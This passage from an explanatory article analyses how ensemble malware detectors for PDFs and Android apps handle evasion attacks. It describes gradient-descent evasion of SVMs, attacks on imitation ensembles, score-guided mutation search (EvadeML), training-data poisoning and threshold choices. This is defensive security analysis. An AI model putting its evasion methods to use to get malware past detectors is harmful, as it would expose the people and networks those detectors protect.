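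The last column shows a drawback of retraining. The original model scored every malicious document at least 0.5, but each retrained forest scored 14 of them below 0.5. Smutz and Stavrou did not consider this harmful, because the 14 had already been close to 0.5 and stayed inside the band. That is reasonable as long as the operator keeps using the band, but with an ordinary vote, retraining would have turned 14 detections into misses.

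Smutz and Stavrou write in their conclusion that only 0.2% of network documents were uncertain, and that excluding these raised the detection rate from 95% to 100% and cut the false positive rate from 0.053% to 0.0050%. These figures match the bottom row, which is for the forest retrained on all 10,000 set-aside documents. That forest left 200 documents uncertain, and excluding them cut its false alarms from 53 to 5. Both models on PDFrate's website had higher uncertain and false positive rates. For the University model, the uncertain rate was 0.46% and the false positive rate fell from 0.15% to 0.055%. For the Contagio model, the uncertain rate was 1.63% and the false positive rate fell from 0.24% to 0.04%.

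The rise in the detection rate comes mostly from how detections are counted. The retrained forest detected 259 of the 273 malicious documents (95%) by an ordinary vote. With the band, it firmly labelled 255 as malicious and the other 18 as uncertain. The 100% detection rate leaves out those 18. That figure fairly describes how reliable the firm verdicts were, but an operator who blocked only firmly malicious documents would have stopped 93% of the malware.

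Retraining also gives attackers a new method, poisoning, which the survey *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018) defines as slipping wrongly labelled examples into the training data to mistrain the classifier. A detector that retrains on files collected during operation is exposed to poisoning because attackers supply some of those files.

The danger is greatest when nobody verifies the labels. Smutz and Stavrou had correct labels because antivirus engines scanned the documents months later, but an operator who wants to retrain this week can't wait for those scans. If PDFrate had retrained on its own majority vote, as Chinavle and colleagues' spam filters did, it would have labeled 95 of the 100 Mimicus files from the FTC scenario as benign and learned to treat their disguise as a sign that a file is safe.

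Correct labels don't remove the risk entirely. An attacker who knows that split votes lead to retraining can predict which files will enter the training set, and could craft some to be included. Smutz and Stavrou acknowledged this and couldn't see an obvious way to exploit it, but they didn't test any such attack. They recommended giving uncertain files a separate, more resource-intensive examination, by a human analyst or by software that runs the file and watches what it does. With 200 files to label out of every 10,000, an operator might have the resources to do that.

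## Does the check work for support vector machines?

The ensembles tested so far were all random forests. In principle, the disagreement check should work for any ensemble whose members vote differently on unfamiliar files. Smutz and Stavrou tested this on an ensemble of 100 SVMs, using attack files from the two Mimicus variants aimed at SVMs. Both variants use the gradient descent and kernel density estimation (GD-KDE) attack.

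### How GD-KDE evades a single SVM

Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) introduced the attack in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, which first appeared in 2013. Šrndić and Laskov later named it and adapted it to PDFrate.

An SVM's score changes smoothly, so an attacker who has the SVM can calculate how much a small change in each feature would raise or lower the score. The list of these rates of change is the gradient. Gradient descent lowers the score by taking many small steps in the direction opposite the gradient. For a linear SVM, the gradient is the list of weights, so the best direction is the same for every file.

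Descent alone has a weakness. Training pins down the score only where there are examples, and elsewhere it can take almost any value. An attacker working on an imitation of the detector may reach a region where the imitation gives a very low score and the real detector doesn't. Biggio and colleagues therefore added a second term:

minimise g(x) − λ · p(x), subject to d(x, x₀) ≤ d_max

Here g(x) is the SVM's score, which is positive for malicious files, and p(x) is an estimate of how densely benign files are packed around x. Kernel density estimation produces p(x) by placing a small hump on each known benign file and adding up their heights at x. The number λ sets how much the density counts, and d_max limits how far x may move from the original file x₀. The attack lowers the score while keeping x where benign files are common. An ensemble's members should agree there, so the density term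 could in principle also help the attack evade the disagreement check.

Biggio and colleagues tested the attack on SVMs trained on 500 PDFs, with keyword counts as features. The attacker could add keywords but not remove them. An attacker with full knowledge of a linear SVM could nearly always evade it with 5 to 10 additions. One who had only 100 PDFs and the SVM's verdicts on them did almost as well. The density term slowed the attack on linear SVMs but made it more successful against some SVMs with curved boundaries. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) also reports reliable evasion using a surrogate model.

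To attack PDFrate, Šrndić and Laskov ran GD-KDE against a surrogate, a single SVM with a curved boundary. In scenario F, without the Contagio training data, the surrogate labelled only 61% of the Contagio documents correctly and classified more than a quarter of the 100 malicious files as benign before the attack began. After the attack, all the files in scenarios F and FT lay far inside the surrogate's benign region. The attack fooled Smutz and Stavrou's own single SVM just as thoroughly, which explains the average malicious probability of 8.9% mentioned earlier.

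GD-KDE can't attack a forest directly, because a tree's vote changes in jumps and has no useful gradient, though other methods can attack trees.

### Different documents or different features?

Smutz and Stavrou counted the votes of their 100 SVMs as they had counted the votes of trees. To find out what makes disagreement among SVMs useful, they varied the share of the training documents and the share of the features that each SVM received. They used a grid search, which tries every combination of the chosen values.

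Varying the training documents, or data bagging, did not help. Smutz and Stavrou gave each SVM all the features but only a random 12.5%, 25% or 50% of the training documents. None of these ensembles flagged any of the 200 attack files. They also did worse on ordinary malware, getting 86, 87 and 92 files out of 100 right, against 98 with the full training set. Smutz and Stavrou were amazed that the full training set worked best in every case. They suspected their training data lacked variety. If so, data bagging might still help with other data.

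Feature bagging made a large difference. Each SVM trained on all the documents but only a random subset of the 202 features. The table shows the results for 100 files per column.

| Features per SVM | Ordinary malware classified correctly | Ordinary benign files passed | Attack files flagged (F) | Attack files flagged (FT) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (about 10) | 100 | 2 | 100 | 99 |
| 7.5% (about 15) | 99 | 41 | 100 | 100 |
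| 10% (about 20) | 98 | 93 | 99 | 92 |
| 12.5% (about 25) | 98 | 94 | 5 | 1 |

Small subsets help, probably because the same disguise then moves some SVMs much further than others. Mimicus can directly change 68 of the 202 features. An SVM with 20 random features would have about seven of those 68 on average, but some SVMs would have only three or four and others ten or more. If every SVM has all the features, the disguise moves them all in much the same way.

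The useful range is very narrow, though. At 5% the ensemble flagged 98 of the 100 benign files, and at 7.5% it flagged 59, which would make it useless in practice. At 12.5% it missed nearly every attack. According to Smutz and Stavrou, using more features brings each member closer to a standard SVM with a single boundary, while using fewer makes the ensemble divide the space more finely and recognise fewer files as benign.

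That explains the direction of the change but not why it is sudden. A likely reason is that GD-KDE moves its files to similar points in feature space, so their vote scores cluster. A small change to the ensemble can then move all of those scores across the edge of the uncertain band at 0.25 together.

Whatever the cause, this is a serious problem for anyone setting up such an ensemble. An operator without attack files would have to choose the share of features from results on ordinary files, where 12.5% does better than 10% by one benign file. With 12.5%, the ensemble would have flagged 6 attack files instead of 191. Smutz and Stavrou could see the attack results when they picked 10%, and they report no test on attacks held out from that choice. They noticed no similar need to tune their random forests, which is a good practical reason to prefer trees.

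### What the SVM ensemble did with the attack files

Smutz and Stavrou also give a fuller breakdown for the 10% ensemble:

| Files (100 each) | Benign | Uncertain (benign) | Uncertain (malicious) | Malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary malware | 0 | 0 | 2 | 98 |
| Ordinary benign files | 93 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| GD-KDE, scenario F | 3 | 97 | 0 | 0 |
| GD-KDE, scenario FT | 8 | 91 | 1 | 0 |

For scenario F, this flags 97 files, compared with 99 in the grid search. The paper doesn't explain the difference, but it hardly affects the result. The SVM ensemble did about as well as PDFrate's forest, which classified 7 of the F files and 4 of the FT files as benign.

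The columns also show that the SVM ensemble relies almost entirely on the uncertain band to catch this attack. Under an ordinary vote, with a threshold of 0.5, it would have labelled 199 of the 200 attack files benign, so an operator would have gained almost nothing by training it. Feature bagging made the members disagree enough to keep most files out of the benign range, but the majority still voted benign.

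The drawback was that 7 of 100 benign files became uncertain. With so few files, the true rate could easily be several points higher or lower. The rate might also be higher on a real network, because the benign files came from the Contagio collection, which presumably supplied the training data too.

### Is there still a boundary to attack?

Smutz and Stavrou concluded that feature bagging makes GD-KDE-style attacks "infeasible" because there is no longer a single predictable boundary to attack. On their conference slides, they described the ensemble as "not susceptible" to GD-KDE attacks. They were more cautious in the paper's discussion, writing that nobody had shown ensembles built with randomness to be vulnerable to similar attacks, but that new approaches might appear.

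Every attack file in the experiment was built to fool a single SVM that used all the features known to the attacker. The ensemble was a different classifier, so the experiment shows that files made for a single SVM don't work well against the ensemble. It provides little evidence about attacks designed to fool an ensemble from the start.

Such an attacker has an obvious way to begin. The vote count moves in jumps, but each SVM behind it still has a smooth score. Averaging the scores of M SVMs gives another smooth function, whose gradient is the average of the members' gradients:

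G(x) = (1/M) · (g₁(x) + … + g_M(x))

∇G(x) = (1/M) · (∇g₁(x) + … + ∇g_M(x))

The result is even simpler for linear SVMs. If a member is trained without a feature, its weight for that feature is zero, so averaging the members' weights produces one linear classifier that covers all the features. An ensemble that decides by this average has a single flat boundary, however many SVMs it contains. An ensemble that counts votes has a more complicated boundary, but the average can still be a guide to it.

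The attacker doesn't need the real ensemble for this and can train an imitation with its own random subsets of features. Biggio and colleagues had already suggested a similar method for future work, in which the attacker trains several classifiers by bagging or on random feature subsets, then averages their output to better estimate the target's score. Smutz and Stavrou later used much the same construction as a defence.

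*Robust Ensemble of Selectively Strengthened and Augmented Predictors* (2026) still presents mutual agreement analysis as a defence that forces an attacker to fool several diverse models at once. That is true, but an attacker can try to do this directly by using the models' averaged gradient.

### An attack on an imitation ensemble

Zhang, Wang and Wang (2018) ran an attack of this kind in *Gradient Correlation*, a study of whether ensembles are harder to evade when the attacker doesn't have the actual classifier. They built ensembles of 100 SVMs, either linear or with curved boundaries, and trained each SVM on a random half of the features. For each kind, they tried both averaging the scores and counting the votes, and attacked both versions using the averaged gradient.

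The attacker trained a surrogate of the same type as the target, either a single SVM or an ensemble. Depending on the scenario, the attacker had between 10% and 100% of the target's training data, or separate but similar data. Zhang, Wang and Wang measured the average number of features the attacker had to change before the target labelled an input benign, and averaged each result over 30 runs. Even with all the training data, the attacker didn't have an exact copy of an ensemble, because the surrogate's random features were selected separately.

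The first dataset contained 4,130 emails, represented by the presence or absence of 200 words. The ensembles were harder to evade than single SVMs when the attacker had more than about 30% of the training data, and easier when the attacker had less. When the attacker had only separate data, the ensembles were always easier to evade.

The second dataset contained 1,000 PDFs, each described by which of 114 keywords it contained, and the attacker could only add keywords. The ensembles and single SVMs were almost equally hard to evade. Evading the ensembles still tended to take fewer changes when the attacker knew less, but this is weak evidence that an ensemble makes a PDF detector more vulnerable. Averaging and voting gave similar results on both datasets, so voting offered no particular protection.

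### Why an ensemble can be easier to imitate

Zhang, Wang and Wang attribute their results to the stability of ensembles. A single SVM trained on a small sample fits chance patterns in that sample, so the attacker's SVM and the target may rely on rather different features. Averaging 100 SVMs removes much of this variation, so two ensembles trained on different samples can have similar gradients, even though each has its own random feature subsets.

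To measure the similarity, they defined gradient correlation, GC. It compares two ways of choosing features to change: by the target's true gradient and by the surrogate's. For n features,

C(k) = (g′₁ + … + g′ₖ) / (g₁ + … + gₖ)

GC = (C(1) + … + C(n)) / n

The g values are the sizes of the target's gradient for each feature, sorted from largest to smallest. The g′ values are the same sizes, sorted by the surrogate's ranking of the features. C(k) is the share of the best possible effect that an attacker gets by changing the surrogate's top k features.

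For example, suppose the target's gradient sizes are 0.6 for feature A, 0.3 for B and 0.1 for C, and the surrogate ranks them B, A, C. An attacker who changes one feature picks B and gets 0.3 when 0.6 was possible, so C(1) is 0.5. With two or three features, both rankings select the same features, so C(2) and C(3) are both 1. GC is the average of the three, about 0.83.

In the experiments, ensembles always had higher gradient correlation than single SVMs. Zhang, Wang and Wang concluded that an attacker could use less than half of an ensemble's training data to imitate it closely, but would need more than 80% of a single SVM's training data to imitate it equally well.

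GC has a flaw that makes this comparison hard to interpret. If the target's gradient is equally large for every feature, GC is 1 for any surrogate, including one that ranks the features at random. Ensembles tend towards such even gradients. *Adversarial Deep Ensemble* (2020) notes that bagging and random feature subsets can produce evenly distributed weights, which earlier researchers had proposed as a defence. Some of the ensembles' higher GC may therefore come from even weights rather than from surrogates that imitate them better.

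Evenly spread weights would also fit the email results. With a single SVM, an attacker who knows the few most important features needs only a few changes, while one who guesses wrongly wastes many. With an ensemble, changing the best features does less damage, but a wrong guess also wastes fewer changes. Ensembles would then be harder for a well-informed attacker to evade and easier for a poorly informed one, as in the email results when the attacker has part of the training data.

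*Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* by Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018) supports the part of the explanation that concerns stability. They show that when an input may move only a limited straight-line distance, an attack built on a surrogate achieves, to a first approximation, a fraction of the effect possible with full knowledge of the target. That fraction is the cosine of the angle between the surrogate's gradient and the target's, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The cosine doesn't automatically rise when gradients are evenly sized, so it would have been a useful check on GC.

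Demontis and colleagues also found that attacks built on a surrogate work better against the target if the surrogate's scores change little from one training sample to another. A surrogate whose scores change a lot has local dips in its score that the target doesn't share, and the attack can get stuck in one. An ensemble's scores should vary less than its members' scores, so this finding supports using an ensemble as the surrogate. But they tested single SVMs and random forests, not ensembles of SVMs.

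### How far do the two studies conflict?

Smutz and Stavrou said that feature bagging leaves an attacker with no boundary to follow, but Zhang, Wang and Wang followed one successfully. Their result is enough to reject the claim that gradient attacks on SVM ensembles are infeasible.

But Zhang, Wang and Wang didn't test the disagreement check. Their attacker succeeded once the ensemble labelled an input benign, whereas an attacker facing the check must also get at least three quarters of the members to vote benign. It is unknown how many of their altered emails and PDFs would have landed in the uncertain band. The ordinary vote also labelled Smutz and Stavrou's attack files benign in 199 of 200 cases, so the two studies agree that attackers can evade the ordinary vote.

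Their ensembles also differed in the fraction of features given to each SVM, the setting that mattered most. Zhang, Wang and Wang used half because earlier work had found that fraction good for accuracy. In the PDFrate tests, the check already failed when each SVM had only one eighth of the features. The best fraction may depend on the features, but SVMs with so many in common are a poor test of an ensemble designed to disagree.

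The missing experiment is to attack an imitation of the 10% ensemble until three quarters of its SVMs vote benign. An attacker limited to 68 of PDFrate's features might not reach that threshold, because each SVM would rely mostly on features that Mimicus can't set directly. The density term might help the attacker by moving the file towards combinations of features that most of the SVMs classify as benign.

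*A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning* (2018) gives some reason to expect that attackers who control more of the features can evade the check. It describes reverse engineering the majority vote of a feature-bagged ensemble by combining information from separate feature subsets. The resulting attacks closely resembled legitimate inputs, so the ensemble members would disagree little on them. Choosing SVMs at random for each prediction might make this harder, since a fixed ensemble gives the attacker a stable target.

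## How should the vote threshold and the uncertain band be set?

An operator can make evasion harder by lowering the vote threshold, so that fewer malicious votes raise an alarm, or by adding an uncertain band, so that the ensemble gives a verdict only when the vote is clear. If the operator treats every uncertain file as an alarm, a threshold of 0.25 and a band from 0.25 to 0.75 stop the same evasions, because in both cases a malicious file passes only if its vote score is 0.25 or less.

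A threshold of 0.25 and the uncertain band treat harmless files differently. In the network test, PDFrate's University model gave 510 of the 99,727 benign PDFs a score above 0.25. With a threshold of 0.25, all 510 are false alarms, up from 150 at the usual threshold of 0.5. With the band, 55 of them are labeled malicious and 455 uncertain. A mail server that deletes whatever the detector labels malicious would therefore lose 510 harmless documents with the lower threshold and 55 with the band. If an analyst opens every flagged file, the workload is the same, and the band only helps to decide which files to open first.

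Smutz and Stavrou expect some operators to skip the uncertain band and adjust the vote threshold instead, lowering it if they mainly fear missed attacks and raising it if they mainly fear false alarms.

The formula for mutual agreement puts both edges of the band at the same distance from 0.5, but an operator can set them separately. The lower edge determines which files get past the detector, and the upper edge determines which alarms count as firm.

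### How many votes does an attacker have to turn?

Suppose 980 of a forest's 1,000 trees vote "malicious" on a piece of malware. To get it past a vote threshold of 0.5, an attacker must flip 480 of those votes, bringing the count down to 500. The attacker must flip 630 votes at a threshold of 0.35 and 730 at 0.25, which is about 50% more than at 0.5.

The number of votes an attacker must flip is a poor measure of the effort required, though. One change to a file can flip the votes of hundreds of trees if they all rely on the same feature, while the last hundred may depend on features the attacker can't alter. Some training methods can certify how many votes a limited change can flip, but an ordinary forest has no such guarantee. The only way to find out what a lower threshold achieves is to look at how real attack files score.

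Smutz and Stavrou tested several vote thresholds on the University model, using 100 Mimicus files whose makers didn't have its training data. Of these files, 84 passed at a threshold of 0.5, 69 at 0.45, 31 at 0.40, 12 at 0.35 and 7 at 0.30. Lowering the threshold further to 0.15 stopped only one more file, and none passed at 0.10.

Most of the benefit came early because 57 of the 100 files scored between 0.35 and 0.45. The scores would cluster elsewhere with a different attack or forest. Against the Contagio model, the Mimicus files made with full knowledge had a median score of 0.28, so a threshold of 0.35 would have missed more than half of them.

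### What does a wider band cost?

The next table shows the University model's results for several agreement thresholds. The counts for harmless PDFs are converted to a rate per 100,000.

| Agreement threshold | Uncertain band | Harmless PDFs marked uncertain | Harmless PDFs labelled malicious | Attack files passed (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0 | 150 | 84 |
| 30% | 0.35 to 0.65 | 256 | 83 | 12 |
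| 50% | 0.25 to 0.75 | 456 | 55 | 7 |
| 80% | 0.10 to 0.90 | 1,270 | 26 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.05 to 0.95 | 3,010 | 12 | 0 |

The uncertain rate for harmless PDFs is 0.256% at the 30% setting, 0.456% at 50%, 1.27% at 80% and 3.01% at 90%. For every 100,000 harmless PDFs, an analyst who spent ten minutes on each one flagged as uncertain or malicious would spend about 57 hours at the 30% setting, 85 hours at 50%, 216 hours at 80% and 504 hours at 90%. At 100%, where a single dissenting tree makes a file uncertain, 46.4% of harmless PDFs would need a review.

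Moving from 30% to 50% flags 172 more harmless files and stops five more of the 100 attack files. Moving from 50% to 80% flags another 785 harmless files and stops the remaining seven attack files. Moving from 80% to 90% flags another 1,726 harmless files, with no attack files left to stop.

The zero is weak evidence for choosing 80%, because it comes from 100 files made by one attack that never aimed for a score of 0.10. Even if those files were a random sample of all possible attacks, zero out of 100 would be compatible with a true rate of about 3%. An attacker who can query the detector can keep changing a file until its score falls below whatever edge the operator has chosen. The workload figures are more reliable because they come from almost 100,000 real documents, although all of them passed through one network.

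Analysts would also find very few malicious documents in the uncertain band on a normal day. The University model scored all 273 malicious documents above 0.75, so all 455 documents in the 50% band were harmless. Smutz and Stavrou think that reviewing such files is more likely to motivate analysts than to dull their attention, because each file they label can improve the classifier. Their retraining results show this improvement, but they didn't study how analysts behave after opening several hundred harmless files in a row.

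The same settings cost far more on Android. This table shows how the random forest built on Drebin's features performed with no malware family withheld:

| Agreement threshold | Benign apps marked uncertain, per 100,000 | Malware labelled benign | Malware marked uncertain | Malware labelled malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2,030 | 4.44% | 8.71% | 86.85% |
| 40% | 3,080 | 3.77% | 11.23% | 84.99% |
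| 50% | 4,530 | 3.16% | 14.90% | 81.95% |

At each setting, the number of uncertain benign files is eight to ten times as high for Android apps as for PDFs. The Android forest is less accurate, so more of its vote scores fall in the uncertain band, away from the two ends of the range. Widening the band from 30% to 50% adds 2,500 of every 100,000 benign apps to the band and catches about 13 more of every 1,000 malicious ones. It also moves nearly 5% of the malware from a firm verdict into the review pile.

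The pile of uncertain apps contains more malware than the PDF one. In the Drebin collection, where about one app in 23 is malicious, roughly one uncertain app in eight would be malware at the 50% setting. That fraction would be lower in a store with a smaller share of malware. The table shows that an agreement threshold can't simply be copied from one detector to another, so an operator has to measure the uncertain rate on their own files. Because none of these apps was an attack on the forest, we can't tell from the table how much the band would help against one.

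### Choosing the band from costs

Smutz and Stavrou leave the choice of threshold to the operator's preferences. Operators can use decision theory to turn those preferences into numbers. C. K. Chow derived the standard rule in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970).

Let p be the probability that a file is malicious. Suppose that any error costs 1, a review costs d and a correct verdict costs nothing. Labelling the file benign then has an expected cost of p, labelling it malicious has an expected cost of 1 − p, and sending it for review costs d. Choosing the cheapest option gives Chow's rule:

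benign if p < d

review if d ≤ p ≤ 1 − d

malicious if p > 1 − d

Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) point out in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* that d, the penalty for review, has to be below 0.5. Otherwise guessing would carry a lower penalty than reviewing, since a coin toss has an average penalty of 0.5.

If the vote score v is used in place of p, the band from 0.25 to 0.75 is right when a review costs a quarter as much as an error. More generally, the matching agreement threshold is 1 − 2d, so a threshold of 30% implies a d of 0.35, 80% implies 0.10, and 90% implies 0.05.

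The rule doesn't require an exact value of p. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of d = 0.2, where it is enough to know that p is above 0.8, and whether it is 0.88 or 0.96 makes no difference. The vote score therefore only has to put files on the correct side of each edge.

Giving false alarms and misses the same weight is harder to defend. In *Using design diversity and optimal adjudication for detecting malicious web scraping*, a doctoral thesis that also covers malware, Magalhães Marques (2022) writes that it is uncommon in security for the two errors to do equal harm. A travel website trying to keep out bots that copy its data loses more from a false alarm than from a miss, because a false alarm may block a customer who wants to buy. With malware, a miss usually does more harm.

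Hu (2011), in *What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?*, gives a version of the rule for unequal costs. If a review costs R, a miss costs M and a false alarm costs F, the edges are:

lower edge = R / M

upper edge = 1 − R / F

For example, let a review cost 1, a false alarm 4 and a miss 20. The lower edge is 1/20, or 0.05, and the upper edge is 1 − 1/4, or 0.75. If a miss cost only 4, the lower edge would rise to 0.25, but the upper edge would stay at 0.75 because it doesn't depend on the cost of a miss. An operator with the original costs but nobody to review files would need a single vote threshold, F / (M + F), which is 4/24, or about 0.17.

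The uncertain band exists only if its lower edge is below its upper edge, which requires R to be less than MF / (M + F). When a miss costs much more than a false alarm, this roughly means that a review must cost less than a false alarm. That is true if the detector deletes files or blocks apps automatically. If a false alarm only leads an analyst to open the file, it costs the same as a review, so the band is pointless and the operator might as well lower the vote threshold.

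### Why a vote score is not a probability

These rules require the probability that a file is malicious, and the vote score can be a poor estimate of it even when nobody is attacking. On the network documents, the Contagio model scored 1,408 files between 0.25 and 0.5. If the scores were probabilities, at least 352 of those files should have been malicious, but none were. Of the 222 files scored between 0.5 and 0.75, more than half should have been malicious, but only 19 (8.6%) were. This is likely because half of the Contagio training files were malicious, compared with fewer than three in 1,000 files on the network.

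Taking the scores at face value can therefore lead to many wasted reviews. In the example above, it moved the University model's lower edge from 0.25 to 0.05, which would add about 2,500 reviews per 100,000 harmless files. If each review has a cost of 1 and each miss a cost of 20, the change lowers the total cost only if it prevents at least 126 misses. There were no misses to prevent on the network documents. The change would have stopped seven more of every 100 Mimicus files, so about 1,800 such files would have to arrive for every 100,000 harmless documents before it lowered the total cost.

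The way the forest is built also affects its vote scores. Olson and Wyner (2018), in *Making Sense of Random Forest Probabilities*, simulated 1,000 examples with 50 features, of which only the first carried any information. Depending on that feature, the true probability of the positive class was either 0.3 or 0.7. One forest considered 30 random features at each split, and its vote scores clustered around these true probabilities. Another considered only one feature at each split, and its scores clustered around 0.5. Both forests had the lowest possible error rate, because a majority vote needs only slightly more than half the trees to be right.

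With a band from 0.35 to 0.65, the first forest would give a verdict on most examples and the second on very few. Smutz and Stavrou suggested that the number of features tried at each split and the tree depth might affect how usefully a forest's trees disagree. Olson and Wyner's simulation is a good reason to test the effect of these settings before relying on a particular band.

Careful tuning can improve a forest's scores on ordinary data. *Random Forest Calibration* (Shaker, 2025) compared many methods for calibrating a forest, which means adjusting its scores so that, for example, 30% of the files scored 0.3 are positive. It found that a well-tuned forest did as well as or better than the leading methods.

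Calibration describes a whole population of files, and an attacker can change that population. Mimicus lowered the scores of malicious files from about 1 to about 0.28 without making them any less malicious. When there is no attack, nearly every document that scores 0.28 may be harmless, but during an attack most of them may be malware. Calibrating on last month's files can't correct for this change.

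*Can We Leverage Predictive Uncertainty to Detect Dataset Shift and Adversarial Examples* (2021) tested 24 Android malware detectors, built by combining four neural-network detectors with six calibration methods. Their uncertainty estimates were useful except on adversarial examples, which are inputs built to fool the detectors. The result doesn't transfer directly from neural networks to forests, but an attacker can change the population of files in the same way against either.

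The uncertain band can also be set without plugging vote scores into Chow's formula. Hendrickx and colleagues consider the formula inappropriate when the probabilities are only estimates, and prefer to choose the band's edges from the costs and the detection and false positive rates measured at each threshold. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* likewise argues that Chow's rule isn't optimal with imperfect estimates, and reports a better trade-off from separate thresholds for each class in tests on remote-sensing images. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) uses conformal prediction, which uses labelled examples to guarantee an error rate. All these methods need labelled files that resemble future ones, which an operator doesn't have for an attack that hasn't happened yet.

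A simpler approach is to start from the number of files that analysts can handle. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) proposes such a method, which limits the reject rates instead of requiring error costs. With the University model, a team that could open 900 harmless documents per 100,000 could set the lower edge at 0.15, which flags 854, but not at 0.10, which flags 1,296. This is probably the soundest way to set the lower edge, because operators have plenty of ordinary traffic to measure and don't have to guess about future attacks.

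The upper edge affects the workload much less. Only 43 harmless documents per 100,000 scored between 0.75 and 0.95, so an operator can choose that edge according to how much damage an automatic false alarm would do.

### Rules that count alarms

Security engineers often combine detectors with a k-out-of-n rule, which raises an alarm when at least k of the n detectors do. A vote threshold is the same kind of rule. For PDFrate's 1,000 trees, a threshold of 0.5 is a 501-out-of-1,000 rule, and 0.25 is a 251-out-of-1,000 rule.

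Magalhães Marques tested small versions on 37 neural networks that classify a program by its activity as it runs, such as processor use and network traffic. The test set had 1,925 malicious and 2,141 benign programs. On average, a single network detected 54.8% of the malware and correctly passed 82.5% of the benign programs. When the networks voted in groups of ten, a rule that required only one alarm detected 83.4% of the malware on average. A rule that required all ten correctly passed 96.2% of the benign programs.

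However, the 1-out-of-10 rule repeats every false alarm that any of its ten networks raises, and the 10-out-of-10 rule misses any malware that even one network misses. Requiring a simple majority hardly changed the typical accuracy. All 37 networks missed the same 101 malicious programs, so no choice of k could have caught them. Similarly, no vote threshold lets a forest catch malware that every tree votes "benign".

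Counting alarms also ignores which detectors raised them. In one group of three networks in the thesis (A, B and C), only B raised an alarm on 420 malicious and 28 benign programs. A and B both raised an alarm, without C, on 87 malicious and 272 benign programs. The best policy for this group is therefore to act when only B raises an alarm, but not when A and B do so without C. No k-out-of-n rule can do this.

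Magalhães Marques built such policies by checking whether past files with each pattern of alarms were mostly malicious or benign, weighting the counts by how serious each type of error was. With equal weights and groups of five, median accuracy was 76%, compared with 69% for a simple majority.

This wouldn't work for a large forest. Three networks can produce only eight patterns of votes, but 1,000 trees can produce 2¹⁰⁰⁰, almost none of which would appear in the training data. Even with small groups of networks, Magalhães Marques ran short of data when dividing the scores into finer steps, and at some cost ratios the tailored policies did slightly worse than a plain 1-out-of-3 rule. The programs were also ordinary malware. An attacker could produce a pattern of votes that was very rare in past files, and the record of those files would then be of little use.

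### What should happen to flagged files?

An uncertain band is useful only if someone reviews the files in it. While a file waits for review, the system has to either hold it or deliver it. If nobody reviews it, holding it amounts to a vote threshold of 0.25, and delivering it amounts to a threshold of 0.75. Delivering unreviewed files is worse than having no band. With the University model, it would have let through 99 of the 100 Mimicus files, compared with 84 under an ordinary vote.

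Smutz and Stavrou compare the band to a spam filter's quarantine folder, which holds messages the filter can't classify reliably. They also stress that the second analysis must differ from the first and complement it, since another detector with the same blind spots would add little.

Chow's rule assumes that the review always gives the right answer. Suppose instead that it misses one malicious file in five. At the 50% setting, 92 of the 100 Mimicus files were uncertain, so the review would miss about 18 of them, more than twice the seven that evaded the band. The operator would then gain more from a better review than from a wider band.

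Smutz and Stavrou also suggest that deployed detectors hide their exact vote scores, which PDFrate's website displays. Without the scores, an attacker whose file drops from 0.9 to 0.8 can't tell that the change worked. Analysts can still use the scores internally to decide which alarms to handle first.

Hiding them has limits, because senders can still learn from the outcome. If a file is quarantined when earlier versions were blocked, its sender can infer that it has left the malicious range. Giving senders the same response for uncertain and malicious files would prevent that inference, but they would still learn when a file gets through. Secrecy also does little against an attacker who knows the features, training data and algorithm, because they can build an offline imitation that gives nearly the same scores.

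## What happens when an attacker searches using the detector's own answers?

An attacker who can submit files to a detector repeatedly can use each answer to decide what to try next. Mimicus sent only its best candidate to the real PDFrate, so it didn't search this way. Two other studies let the attacker search against PDFrate and Hidost directly, starting from the same 500 malicious PDFs. EvadeML, the attack program of Xu and colleagues, received the detector's score for every file. EvadeHC, which Hung Dang, Yue Huang and Ee-Chien Chang presented in *Evading Classifiers by Morphing in the Dark*, received only "accept" or "reject".

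### A search guided by scores

EvadeML works rather like selective breeding. The program makes 48 randomly altered versions of a malicious file, called variants, and checks two things about each one. The detector gives it a score, and a sandbox opens it in a virtual machine to see whether the malware still works. For PDFrate, the fitness of a working variant depends on its vote score v:

fitness = 0.5 − v

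A variant whose malware no longer works gets the lowest possible fitness, and the program replaces it. The program then alters the fittest variants again, for up to 20 generations, so one attempt can use about 960 variants. The search succeeds when the fitness rises above 0, which means a working variant has a vote score below 0.5. For Hidost, fitness is the SVM's score with the sign reversed.

EvadeML found evasive variants of all 500 files against both detectors. On one desktop computer, the search took an average of 16 minutes per file against PDFrate and 5 minutes against Hidost. The sandbox could test about 1,000 variants an hour, so those times correspond to roughly 270 and 80 variants per file.

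The averages are low partly because EvadeML tries a sequence of changes that worked on one file on other files too. One sequence found for PDFrate worked on 155 of the 500 files. Some files took much longer. Xu and colleagues reran the failed searches with the sequences collected so far and needed four rounds to evade PDFrate for every file.

Files with starting scores below 0.95 were mostly easier to get past PDFrate than files with higher scores. Dang and colleagues saw the same pattern in their own attack. In these searches, at least, the work required was somewhat related to the number of votes that had to change.

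The 500 files came from a set of 10,980 malicious PDFs, but they were not a random sample. Xu and colleagues kept only files that contacted the network in their sandbox, that their software could process, and that both detectors recognised. Most of the exclusions came from the sandbox, which ran one old version of a PDF reader, and the remaining files exploited only two software flaws. Hidost recognised only 502 of the last 1,384 candidates, even before any search began. Xu and colleagues argue that a real attacker wouldn't face most of these limits, because attackers can build a test for whatever harm their own malware does. That seems right, but it doesn't show whether other kinds of malware would be as easy to disguise.

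Both studies also attacked Šrndić and Laskov's reimplementation of PDFrate, which uses the 135 documented features instead of all 202. It classifies ordinary files about as well as the original, but the original might have been harder to evade.

### Why EvadeML's success doesn't defeat the disagreement check

EvadeML counted any working variant that scored below 0.5 as a success. In the example that Xu and colleagues analyse in detail, the original file had a vote score of 0.998 and the evasive variant scored 0.43. An ordinary vote would pass that variant, but the usual uncertain band would flag it.

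Many of the other variants probably ended in the band too, since the program had already met its goal once a score fell below 0.5. The 500 successes are therefore evidence against the ordinary vote, but not against the disagreement check.

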